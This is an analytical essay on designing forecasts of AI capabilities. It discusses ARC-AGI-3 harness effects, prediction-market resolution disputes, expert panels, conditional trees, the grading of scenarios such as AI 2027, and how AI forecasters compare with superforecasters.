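Forecasters could also ask for higher reliability without choosing skills, as LEAP did by asking about the 80% horizon instead of the 50% one. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

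## Questions that leave the task open

An index built from benchmarks covers only tasks that somebody chose before the forecast. A question can avoid this limit by leaving the task open and specifying how to choose it later. The task could be drawn at random, set by test designers who keep their tasks secret, or chosen by experts looking back from the end date.

### Tasks chosen after the forecast

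Suppose forecasters predict what share of 100 freelance jobs, drawn at random from those advertised in December 2030, AI will be able to do. They don't need to know what the jobs will be. Someone then draws the sample, gives the jobs to AI systems and asks clients to judge the results. Future exams work in much the same way, since nobody has written the 2030 papers yet.

The sample has to be fairly large. If AI could do 30% of advertised jobs, its score on a random sample of 20 would typically be off by about 10 percentage points. With 100 jobs, the typical error is about five points. Employers may also stop advertising jobs that AI does well, so the score could fall even as AI improves.

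A question about jobs written in 2016 would have missed in-context learning, since even the agents of late 2025 could complete very few freelance projects. A question about exams would have worked better, as long as it was about the average mark instead of a pass. Judging by its score on SAT analogies, GPT-3 would probably have scored noticeably higher across many subjects than any earlier single program.

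ARC-AGI-3 is the best-documented test that uses unseen tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, launched it in March 2026 with 135 small computer games made by its own designers. A player sees a grid of coloured cells, has a few keys and a cursor, and gets no instructions, not even a goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize Foundation, 2026). The foundation keeps 110 of the games private. About ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation included a game only if at least two finished it on their first attempt.

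For each level, the AI's score is the number of actions a typical successful person took divided by the number the AI took, with the result squared. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 therefore scores (10/100)² = 1% on that level. In March, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%.

### How the setup decides the answer

Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one. A harness is the software that passes information between a model and a test. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and it condenses the record of a long game instead of cutting off the beginning. At low reasoning effort, the scores were further apart, at 17.5% and 98.0%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

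| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The adapted scores for November come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The standard ones come from Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

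ARC Prize had a good reason to start with one plain harness, because a score from a specialised harness partly reflects the work of the people who built it. A harness that outside researchers built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. But OpenAI pointed out in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the plain harness threw away a model's reasoning after every move, which OpenAI's own products don't do. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised GPT-5.6 Sol from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. ARC Prize replied that a standardised approach keeps comparisons fair, according to the news site The Decoder. ARC Prize has reported both scores since September.

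So a question asking whether any model would reach 90% in 2026 has two defensible answers. A model reached 90% on the adapted harness in September, but neither of the leading models in November had done so on the standard one.

People did bet on this test on Manifold, where users write their own questions and trade mostly in play money. The question *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* stood at 16% with about seven months to go, and one trader put the chance below 1%. Much of the discussion was about what "human baseline" meant. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that ARC Prize first compared AI with the second-best person on each level, then switched to the median person in April. Under either definition, the baseline corresponds to a score of 100%, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the public games.

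The April change also affected Manifold's *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* Its creator would have preferred to keep the old scoring but couldn't, because ARC Prize doesn't publish the private results needed to calculate it. An earlier Manifold question, *Will the ARC-AGI grand prize be claimed by end of 2025?*, fixed its threshold at 85% even if the organisers changed theirs. Such a clause helps only if someone keeps publishing the original measure.

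Cost limits can matter as much as scoring. Metaculus' *By what year will an AI achieve at least 85%* and Manifold's *By when will 85% be reached on the public evaluation set* were both about the original ARC puzzles. The Metaculus question resolved to 20 December 2024, a year and a half before the median forecast, which came from only four people. The Manifold question resolved "no" for the start of 2025 because OpenAI's o3, which had passed 85%, had exceeded Manifold's limit of roughly $10,000 in running costs.

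A question asked in 2016 about unseen games would have missed in-context learning, because even the models that scored under 1% in March 2026 were very good at learning from prompts. ARC Prize, which designed the test, had expected people to stay more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games, but on the adapted harness GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Leaving the task open removes one source of error, but forecasters can still misjudge how fast scores will rise.

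### Conditions on how the system learns

A question can also leave the task open but restrict how a system may learn it. An example is "When will one system, with no task-specific training and at most ten examples, manage most of a varied set of new tasks?" The "one system" condition is meant to exclude a collection of specialist programs, and the other two conditions exclude training on thousands of labelled examples.

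The 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues used such conditions but tied each one to a fixed task. In one question, a system had to translate speech in a new language after learning that language only from subtitled films, though it could train on ordinary data for other languages. Respondents expected this in ten years. A question that applied the same kind of condition to an open set of text tasks would have come close to describing GPT-3.

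The details could still have excluded GPT-3. In 2016, "training" a system usually meant giving it labelled examples, so a strict reader might have thought that "no task-specific training" ruled out the ten examples. The limit of ten could also have excluded many of GPT-3's best results, which used more.

It is also hard to check what a system has learned from. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on an older ARC puzzle in which numbers stand for colours. The prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour, but the model named the right colours. This particular puzzle was new to the model, but it had probably seen many of the same type in training.

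People also argue over what counts as "one system". After trading began on Manifold's *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, its author had to explain that a model could use general-purpose software such as Claude Code, but not software built for ARC. On Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, the author leaned towards excluding outside software, and a trader replied that nobody could define the term objectively.

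### Rewriting a question from 2016

The survey's question about recognising an object, such as a platypus, from one image can show how much these details matter. Grace and colleagues required the system to perform as well as a typical person, but let it train on labelled images of other objects first. The median forecast was 9.4 years. GPT-3 could not have met the requirement because it processed only text.

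A first draft of a broader version might read:

> By the end of 2020, will one program be able to do new text tasks after seeing some solved examples of each?

The phrase "able to" needs a threshold. The original threshold was the level of a typical person, which GPT-3 would often have missed. A lower one would require the examples to raise the program's score by at least 10 percentage points. GPT-3's score rose that much with one example on three of the seven tasks tabulated earlier from Brown and colleagues' paper, and with several examples on five. A limit of ten examples would therefore leave the result in doubt. A limit of 100 would favour GPT-3 and still exclude training on thousands.

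The draft could resolve "yes" without any new ability, because software that already existed in 2016 could meet its terms. Microsoft Excel's Flash Fill, introduced in 2013, completes a column after the user types an example or two, so it could add "-ora" to a list of words. A simple statistical program can only guess how to sort film reviews before training, but after training on 100 labelled reviews it can sort new ones better than chance. Both would gain 10 points on some tasks.

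The 10-point rule also has the opposite problem, because the best systems would fail it. A program that gets 95% from a description of the task alone can't gain 10 points from examples. Comparing the program with older software, instead of with its own score without examples, solves both problems.

A developer could also put hundreds of specialist programs behind one screen and call them one program. Rather than define what may be inside it, the question can require judges to write the tasks after the developer hands the program over. Specialists then help only if the developer guessed the tasks. With these changes, the question becomes:

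> Will a program announced by 31 December 2020 pass at least 10 of 20 new text tasks, using no more than 100 solved examples of each?

The resolution criteria could be:

- Five judges with no ties to the developer write the tasks after receiving the program. Both the questions and the answers are text, and at least 15 tasks depend on what words mean.
- The judges replace any task that they find on the web. They also replace any task on which fewer than two out of five adults, given the same examples, get 80% right.
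- The developer may train the program on anything beforehand. It picks one group of settings from those it offers to users, keeps them for all 20 tasks, and changes nothing once the judges start writing.
- For each task, the program gets a description, the examples, and one try at each of 100 fresh test items.
- It passes a task if it scores at least 20 points more than any single program that was publicly available on 1 July 2016 and follows the same rules.
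- If the developer refuses the test, the judges use published results that meet these conditions. If there are none by 30 June 2021, the answer is "no".

GPT-3 would probably have passed. A general-purpose program from 2016 could not have learned to answer trivia questions or complete SAT analogies from 100 examples, so it would have scored far below GPT-3. But Brown and colleagues' tests are an imperfect guide, because some tasks were not new and most adults would fail the trivia. GPT-3 would also have failed some tasks, as it failed the word-meaning test.

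The question still has loopholes. The judges might favor the kinds of tasks they know AI finds hard, and the question could resolve "no" because a company kept a capable model secret. The thresholds also rely on hindsight, since someone in 2016 could not have known that 10 tasks and 20 points would suit GPT-3. It would be safer to ask how many of the 20 tasks the program will pass, because a result of seven would still show something new. Running the test would take judges days of work, which is one drawback of choosing a more relevant question over one that is easier to settle.

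### Letting a panel judge

Experts can also judge AI as a whole at the end date, so nobody has to write a test. In 2025, for example, LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of its panellists would then choose each description as the best match. In the slow scenario, AI handles about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and develops new cancer cures by itself.

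The institute first reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one 28%. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that the survey had asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. A respondent would answer 30% for the slow scenario whether they were 51% or 99% sure that 30% of panellists would choose it. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will get 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

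The two numbers can be close. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 60% chance, and thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens and 5% if it doesn't. The expert should then expect an average share of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%. But an expert who reports the most likely share instead will answer 90%. And if 23% of panellists would choose "rapid" whatever happened, a forecast of 23% would contain no information about AI.

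Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the LEAP report, defended the method because it gives the question an answer that organisers can check, so they can reward accurate forecasters. Murphy agreed to add that the scenarios were only the best match. By 2 December 2025 the institute had gone further and corrected the report. In the corrected version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

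Bouchard also thought the slow scenario was too ambitious to be the lowest option, since it left no place for AI that barely improved. Murphy replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The choice has since become harder, because panellists in 2030 may have to weigh AI's progress in mathematics against a lack of household robots. In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, which is no longer true in mathematics. But in late 2025, Metaculus forecasters didn't expect household robots like those in the scenario until mid-2032.

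A panel looking back from the end of 2020 could have taken GPT-3 into account even if no scenario mentioned it. But because GPT-3 was received quietly, the panel might have needed to vote again a few years later. And a verdict of "rapid" would not have shown which ability was responsible.

### Asking what the list left out

A question can let panellists name the ability themselves. In 2016, a survey could have added a final question: "At the end of 2020, will experts say that the most important new AI ability since 2016 is one that none of these 32 questions covers?" This would have turned the probability set aside for "none of the above" into a forecast that someone could score.

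To resolve the question, the organisers could pick 15 researchers at random from those who published at a named conference. Each would name one ability without seeing the list. A second group would merge answers that mean the same thing, such as "few-shot learning" and "learning from a prompt", and then compare the most common answer with the list.

This group needs a rule for what "covers" means. Under a loose rule, a question covers an ability if the ability helps with the task. In-context learning helps with translation and essay writing, which were both on the list, so the answer would be "no". Under a stricter rule, a question covers an ability only if a system that newly gained it would meet the question's criteria. GPT-3 could learn new tasks from a prompt, but this was not enough to match a team of expert translators or earn high grades for essays, so the answer would be "yes". Whoever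 writes the question has to choose the rule before the forecast, or the second group will effectively decide the result.

Under the stricter rule, the question might have resolved "yes" even if the panel had ignored GPT-3, because DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 made a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes at the end of November 2020 and none of the 32 questions concerned proteins. A "yes" would have shown that the list was incomplete, but forecasters would not have learned in advance which ability was missing.

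List writers can also cheat by adding an item so vague that it covers almost anything, such as "AI makes major progress with language". Requiring resolution criteria for each item makes this harder. The question would be most useful if organisers repeated it each year with a new list. After a decade they would have up to ten results, a small sample but a better basis for setting the size of the reserve than a guess.

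## Question sets, scenarios and open-ended forecasts

A forecasting question yields one number, even if it leaves the task open. Some researchers use many questions together to track a development too large for any one of them. Other forecasters write out what they expect to happen instead of answering questions, which lets them describe abilities nobody has asked about.

### Clusters of small questions

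To resolve the conflict between rigour and relevance, Tetlock proposed asking clusters of short-term questions that together bear on a big debate. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried a simplified version in 2020 on its forecasting site Foretell, which had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mostly graduate students.

Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020), in *Future Indices*, started from three scenarios for 2025. In one of them, tensions between the United States and China rise while the AI industry declines. They listed trends that would lead to each scenario, then chose metrics for each trend. For rising tensions, these were trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American opinion of China and Chinese flights into Japanese airspace. Forecasters predicted each metric, and the team compared their forecast with a projection from past data:

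trend departure = gap between forecast and projection / width of the projection's 95% confidence interval

For example, forecasters expected trade of $505 billion in 2021, which was $142 billion below the projection. Dividing that gap by the width of the interval, $156 billion, gives a departure of 0.9. The actual figure for 2019 was $109 billion below its projection, but the interval was only $71 billion wide, so the departure was larger, at 1.5. The four metrics for rising tensions had an average departure of 0.6.

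CSET's *Crowd performance analysis* looked at the first 16 metrics to resolve and found early signs that forecasters could tell when a trend was about to change. CSET also tried the method on relations between the Pentagon and Silicon Valley, this time choosing the questions after interviewing people involved.

The 11 metrics in the first trial included AI contracts, technology companies' revenue and machine-learning job adverts. None measured what an AI system could do, although CSET published the results five months after the GPT-3 paper. A cluster of metrics on ability might still have missed GPT-3 if it had tracked the record on each benchmark, because GPT-3 mostly fell short of those records. Tracking the best average score by any single system across many benchmarks would have worked better.

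### Conditional trees

CSET's method doesn't show which metrics are worth forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to measure this in a study of AI risk, *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024). The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Their "ultimate question" was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100. They defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

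Each interviewee gave a probability of extinction, then suggested events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, and would change that probability a lot. The events had to be at least 10% likely. The interviewee picked the best one, gave a new probability assuming it happened, and usually repeated the exercise for two later dates. The result is a conditional tree, a diagram of events and the probabilities that follow from each. Interviewees didn't have to write resolution criteria, because a separate team turned their ideas into 75 forecasting questions.

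To calculate how informative a question is, let *p* be a forecaster's current probability for the ultimate question and *q* the probability after learning whether the event happened. The size of the change is

KL = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The value of information is the average of this quantity over the two possible answers, weighted by the forecaster's probability for each. McCaslin and colleagues then divide it by −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), the value of learning the answer to the ultimate question itself. The result is the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the question should remove.

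In an invented example, a forecaster gives the ultimate outcome a 10% chance and an earlier event a 20% chance, and would raise the first estimate to 30% if the event happened. To be consistent, the forecaster must lower it to 5% if the event doesn't happen. Learning whether the event happened would then remove, on average, 13.6% of the uncertainty about the outcome. If the event had only a 1% chance but would still raise the estimate to 30%, the average reduction would be just 0.5%.

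This makes the measure poor at finding surprises, because someone who badly underestimates the chance of a new ability will also calculate that it is hardly worth asking about.

McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with ten popular ones from Metaculus and Manifold, using ratings from superforecasters. Here are some of the results:

| Subject of the question | Origin | Uncertainty removed |
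|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and governments respond badly | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI cuts many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Deep-learning revenue keeps doubling every two years | Interviews | 1.68% |
| AI passes a Turing test | Platforms | 0.27% |
| AI makes purchases on its own | Interviews | 0.02% |
| Robots play football | Platforms | 0.02% |
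| A language model plays chess | Platforms | 0.00% |

Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the others. But only seven or eight superforecasters rated the questions, and one person's strong opinion could raise a question's score. On average, these superforecasters put the chance of extinction at 0.25%, while the experts put it at 16.8%. The comparison may also favour the interview questions, because the team had screened most of them with the same superforecasters. The screening was a weak guide to the final scores, though, since the highest-scoring question had failed it.

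The low score for chess means how well a language model plays chess wouldn't change these forecasters' minds about extinction. It might be much more informative about general ability, because a program trained to predict text that also plays good chess has learned something beyond ordinary writing. A study of general capability would need its own ultimate question, such as whether one system will be able to do most text tasks.

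The interviews did bring up subjects that the platforms lacked. A member of the team checked 31 ideas about alignment, meaning whether AI systems do what their developers intend, and judged that existing questions fully or mostly covered only two. Many experts said the format had made them think in new ways, but they also tended to suggest dramatic, unlikely events. The work took more than 20 interviews and a lot of question writing.

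### Forecasts that depend on a test result

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot that used AI evaluation results as the earlier events. Eight experts and ten superforecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. The pilot measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. Progress would have tripled in speed if effective compute grew as much in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

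The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. That result would remove most of the disagreement, mainly by raising the superforecasters' median. Beating people on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would matter much less, because many participants already expected it by 2027.

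The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. The experts' median probability was over 18% for each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, while the superforecasters' was under 0.5%. Assuming that AI progress tripled in speed did not close the gap.

### Writing a scenario

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 looks like*, a year-by-year story about AI. He described 2022 as realistically as he could, then assumed that description was right and used it to work out 2023. He repeated this for each year up to 2026.

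In the 2024 chapter, AI systems write "notes-to-self" so that each step of their thinking can build on the last, though this works less well than people had hoped. In the 2025 chapter, developers care less about making models bigger than about running them for longer, in "bureaucracies" of cooperating models. In the 2026 chapter, AI assistants finally become useful for serious work. People now call the notes chain-of-thought reasoning, and the bureaucracies are much like today's agent software.

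None of the 2010s surveys and platform questions discussed earlier covered a model that improves its answers by writing notes to itself. Someone may have written such a question elsewhere by 2021, and the idea wasn't entirely new, since GPT-3 users had already found that step-by-step working helped. Kokotajlo told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had asked what the obvious next step was for the technology of the time and had been somewhat lucky with the years.

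The scenario also covers how chatbots would come to talk about their own feelings and place in the world. Kokotajlo says nobody had asked about this, and that he thought of it only because the story had reached that point. Scenarios have an advantage over lists of questions here, because working out the consequences of one development can lead a writer to another.

Other parts were wrong. Kokotajlo expected political groups to split into separate internets, each with its own AI propaganda, and thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024. He also expected developers to produce agents by training language models on games, especially the negotiation game *Diplomacy*, but they mostly used mathematics, programming and web research.

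*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) identified 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 right, 9 partly right or unclear, and 7 wrong. Accuracy was lower for later years, falling from 7 out of 9 for 2022 to 7 out of 16 for 2024. Technical predictions were generally more accurate than those about society.

### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and several colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario with more numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) measured the pace of AI progress relative to the scenario, with 100% meaning exactly on schedule.

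In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that overall progress on quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as its scenario, AI 2027, had predicted. A preliminary update in July raised this to about 75%. The group judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with the predicted $18 billion.

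The overall figure depends on how the grader combines the measures. Averaging all the predictions without first grouping them by type would have given 75% in February, but Lifland and Kokotajlo consider that a worse method. They also had to decide which forecast to grade, because the published graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was at 66% of the pace on that graph but 104% of the pace on a corrected one.

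### Kind grading and selective memory

Vague predictions are easy to grade generously. One of the 35 predictions from the 2021 scenario was "the hype is building". The grader judged the whole list in about an hour, mostly by intuition. Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted the "spirit" of a prediction about coding agents that take instructions through Slack or Teams, although they didn't think people instructed agents that way especially often. In comments on the AI Futures Project's blog, readers and authors still disagree about what the scenario predicted for particular dates.

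Lenient grading probably doesn't explain the whole result. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was slower than their own scenario predicted on most of the numbers, and Kokotajlo called his propaganda prediction a miss. But grades from an outsider who didn't know which scenario was famous would be more convincing.

Forgotten scenarios are harder to correct for. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* used the 2021 scenario's success to recommend the new one, but readers would have heard much less about the 2021 scenario if it had failed. *2025 in AI predictions* collects less successful forecasts, including one that AI would score 75% on the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam by the end of the year. The best score it found was 37.2%. *Situational Awareness* (2026) graded eight major predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay of the same name and found three on track, one clearly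 wrong and four too early to decide.

Kokotajlo wrote his story for a workshop, so a fairer test would be to grade every scenario from that workshop. Ordinary questions also provide some evidence. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in AI Digest's survey about 2025, but it lists only staff who agreed to share their names.

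Even a good scenario will almost certainly get something wrong. If it makes 35 independent predictions, each with a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is about one in 260,000. Readers need to know which parts the writer is confident about, but most scenarios don't give a probability for each part. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy* discusses a review that found good evidence for forecasting by human judgement but little for foresight methods, which include scenarios. The review attributes this partly to a lack of interest in testing those methods.

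### Tasks in pairs

Cotra used a format between a scenario and a set of formal questions. In January 2026, alongside her index and time-horizon forecasts, she chose five areas and named two tasks in each. She gave AI about an 80% chance of completing the easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of completing the harder one. On her blog Planned Obsolescence, she reported the status of these forecasts as of 13 August.

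| Area | Easier task (80%) | In August | Harder task (20%) | In August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Match a ten-year-old at *Pokémon* | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Organising | Children's party for about 20 | Unclear | Wedding for 100 | Far from done |
| Video | Coherent four-minute story | Close | Ten-minute film of festival standard | Not done |
| Designing games | Simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Excellent ten-hour text game | Not done |
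| Mathematics | Hardest Olympiad problem of 2026 | Done | Paper for a top journal | Arguably done |

Pairing the tasks shows roughly how far AI has got in each area, which a single pass-or-fail question can't do. It works only if the two tasks differ enough in difficulty, and Cotra now thinks her video tasks were too close.

Ten tasks are also too few for a reliable score. If the tasks marked "probably" and "arguably" count as successes and nothing else changes by the end of the year, her Brier score will be 0.22. If AI also manages the party and the short video, her score will be 0.10.

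Grading was difficult even with help from two AI models, Fable and Sol. Fable judged that AI had probably organised a children's party but that nobody had publicised it. Sol disagreed, and Cotra sided with Sol. Fable also judged at first that AI had managed the four-minute video, but when Cotra asked for examples, the models found only simpler scenes, such as fish swimming. AI had produced the results for the mathematics paper, but several people doubted that it could explain them well enough for a journal.

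### Letting the forecaster write the answer

Open-ended forecasting uses questions that don't list the possible answers. The forecaster writes one or more answers, usually with probabilities, and a person or AI model later decides whether any match what happened. This goes further than asking whether a list will omit an important ability, because the forecaster has to say what the ability will be.

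Suppose someone in 2016 had asked, "What will be the most important new AI ability by the end of 2020?" A forecaster might have answered "expert translation" (40%), "beating the best StarCraft players" (30%) and "one program that learns new text tasks from examples" (10%), leaving 20% for anything else. If a judge had later chosen the third answer, the squared errors for the named answers would have added up to 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.9² = 1.06. A forecaster who gave only the first two answers, with the same probabilities, would have had a worse score of 1.25, because the missing answer would count as 0%. Forecasters therefore get some credit for naming the correct answer, even if they think it unlikely.

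The score depends on what the judge counts as a match. "Better language software" could match almost any advance in processing text, so forecasters would have an incentive to be vague. Organisers could require each answer to include an example of a task that the predicted system could do and existing systems can't. They could also have several judges grade the answers without seeing who wrote them.

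Researchers have begun to train AI models on open-ended questions, including OpenForecaster, from researchers in Germany's Max Planck Society. According to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus' experiments and other research, training on resolved questions has brought several small models, including OpenForecaster, closer to the previous generation of leading models. Machines can grade answers fairly easily when they are names or places. Grading a forecast of the "most important new ability" is much harder, because two reasonable judges could choose different abilities.

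An early attempt to use a model to grade free text had mixed results. The person who graded Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also gave the text to OpenAI's o3-mini. It picked out 29 predictions, of which 23 were valid. Its correctness scores, on a scale from 0 to 2, differed from the person's by an average of 0.75, partly because it couldn't search the web. It also graded a prediction about 2030 as if that year had already passed. Newer models are better, but Cotra's experience with the videos suggests that someone still needs to check the evidence they cite.

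### When AI systems make the forecasts

Alexander reports that AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. As recently as October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future* that superforecasters still led on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark of real-world questions. They mentioned that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two.

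By July 2026, several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. A straight-line projection of the trend had predicted parity in November, so it was fairly accurate here.

Some people, including Good Judgment in *Not So Fast*, object to comparing improving AI systems with a fixed human score from 2024. Good Judgment employs many superforecasters. In Metaculus's comparisons up to May 2026, its professional forecasters also stayed ahead of AI. For some ForecastBench questions, entrants receive the current price from a prediction market. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that no entrant, human or AI, had reliably beaten that price by August.

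AI systems have a clearer advantage in cost. Alexander estimates that hiring a team of superforecasters for one problem takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars. The most successful AI systems in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 cost about $1.40 per question. At that price, the $2,500 that Steinhardt paid Samotsvety for a forecast about MATH would cover almost 1,800 questions.

AI systems could make conditional trees much easier to produce. McCaslin and colleagues asked superforecasters about all 16 combinations of answers to four questions. Ten such questions would have 1,024 combinations, too many to ask a person about but manageable for an AI system. However, AI systems did noticeably worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year ago. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought the systems had improved since then but were still behind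 the best superforecasters.

AI forecasters have also repeated the human mistake of underestimating AI, as their 5% forecast for a Millennium problem showed. Asking one of them a thousand questions won't cancel out an error that affects all its answers, but it could help measure that error. If AI-related events that a system rates 10% likely happen 25% of the time, its users can raise its later forecasts. Metaculus found that a similar adjustment to AI forecasts across all subjects improved their average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. But an adjustment based on questions about benchmarks and company revenue may not suit forecasts of a new kind of ability.

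Someone also has to write the questions. For *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, Good Judgment asked four leading chatbots to write forecasting questions about Russia's war in Ukraine. ChatGPT favoured questions about action by the United Nations, where Russia can veto Security Council resolutions. If AI systems write weak questions, making forecasts easier to produce will mostly result in more forecasts that nobody needs.

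### What each method can catch

The methods differ most in how much someone must put into words before the forecast.

| Method | What it can catch | Main cost | How well people can score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question clusters | Broad changes that show up in existing data | Choosing metrics and recruiting forecasters | Well for each metric, poorly for the scenario |
| Conditional trees | Events that experts can imagine and consider reasonably likely | Interviews and question writing | Well for early events, too late for the ultimate question |
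| Scenarios | Abilities and side effects that nobody has asked about | A writer's time, then careful grading | Poorly unless the text has dates and numbers |
| Paired tasks | Uneven progress across chosen areas | Choosing tasks at the right difficulty | Fairly well, but usually with few tasks |
| Open-ended forecasts | Anything the forecaster can describe | Judging whether answers match | Well for names and places, less well for new abilities |

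None of these methods has a record of predicting a capability like in-context learning before a weak version existed. An expert in 2016 might have described it in a conditional-tree interview, then dropped it for being less than 10% likely. Kokotajlo's scenario is the best example of describing abilities in advance, but he wrote it a year after GPT-3 appeared and could start from what that model did. A scenario writer in 2016 would first have had to guess that text prediction would produce a program worth writing about.
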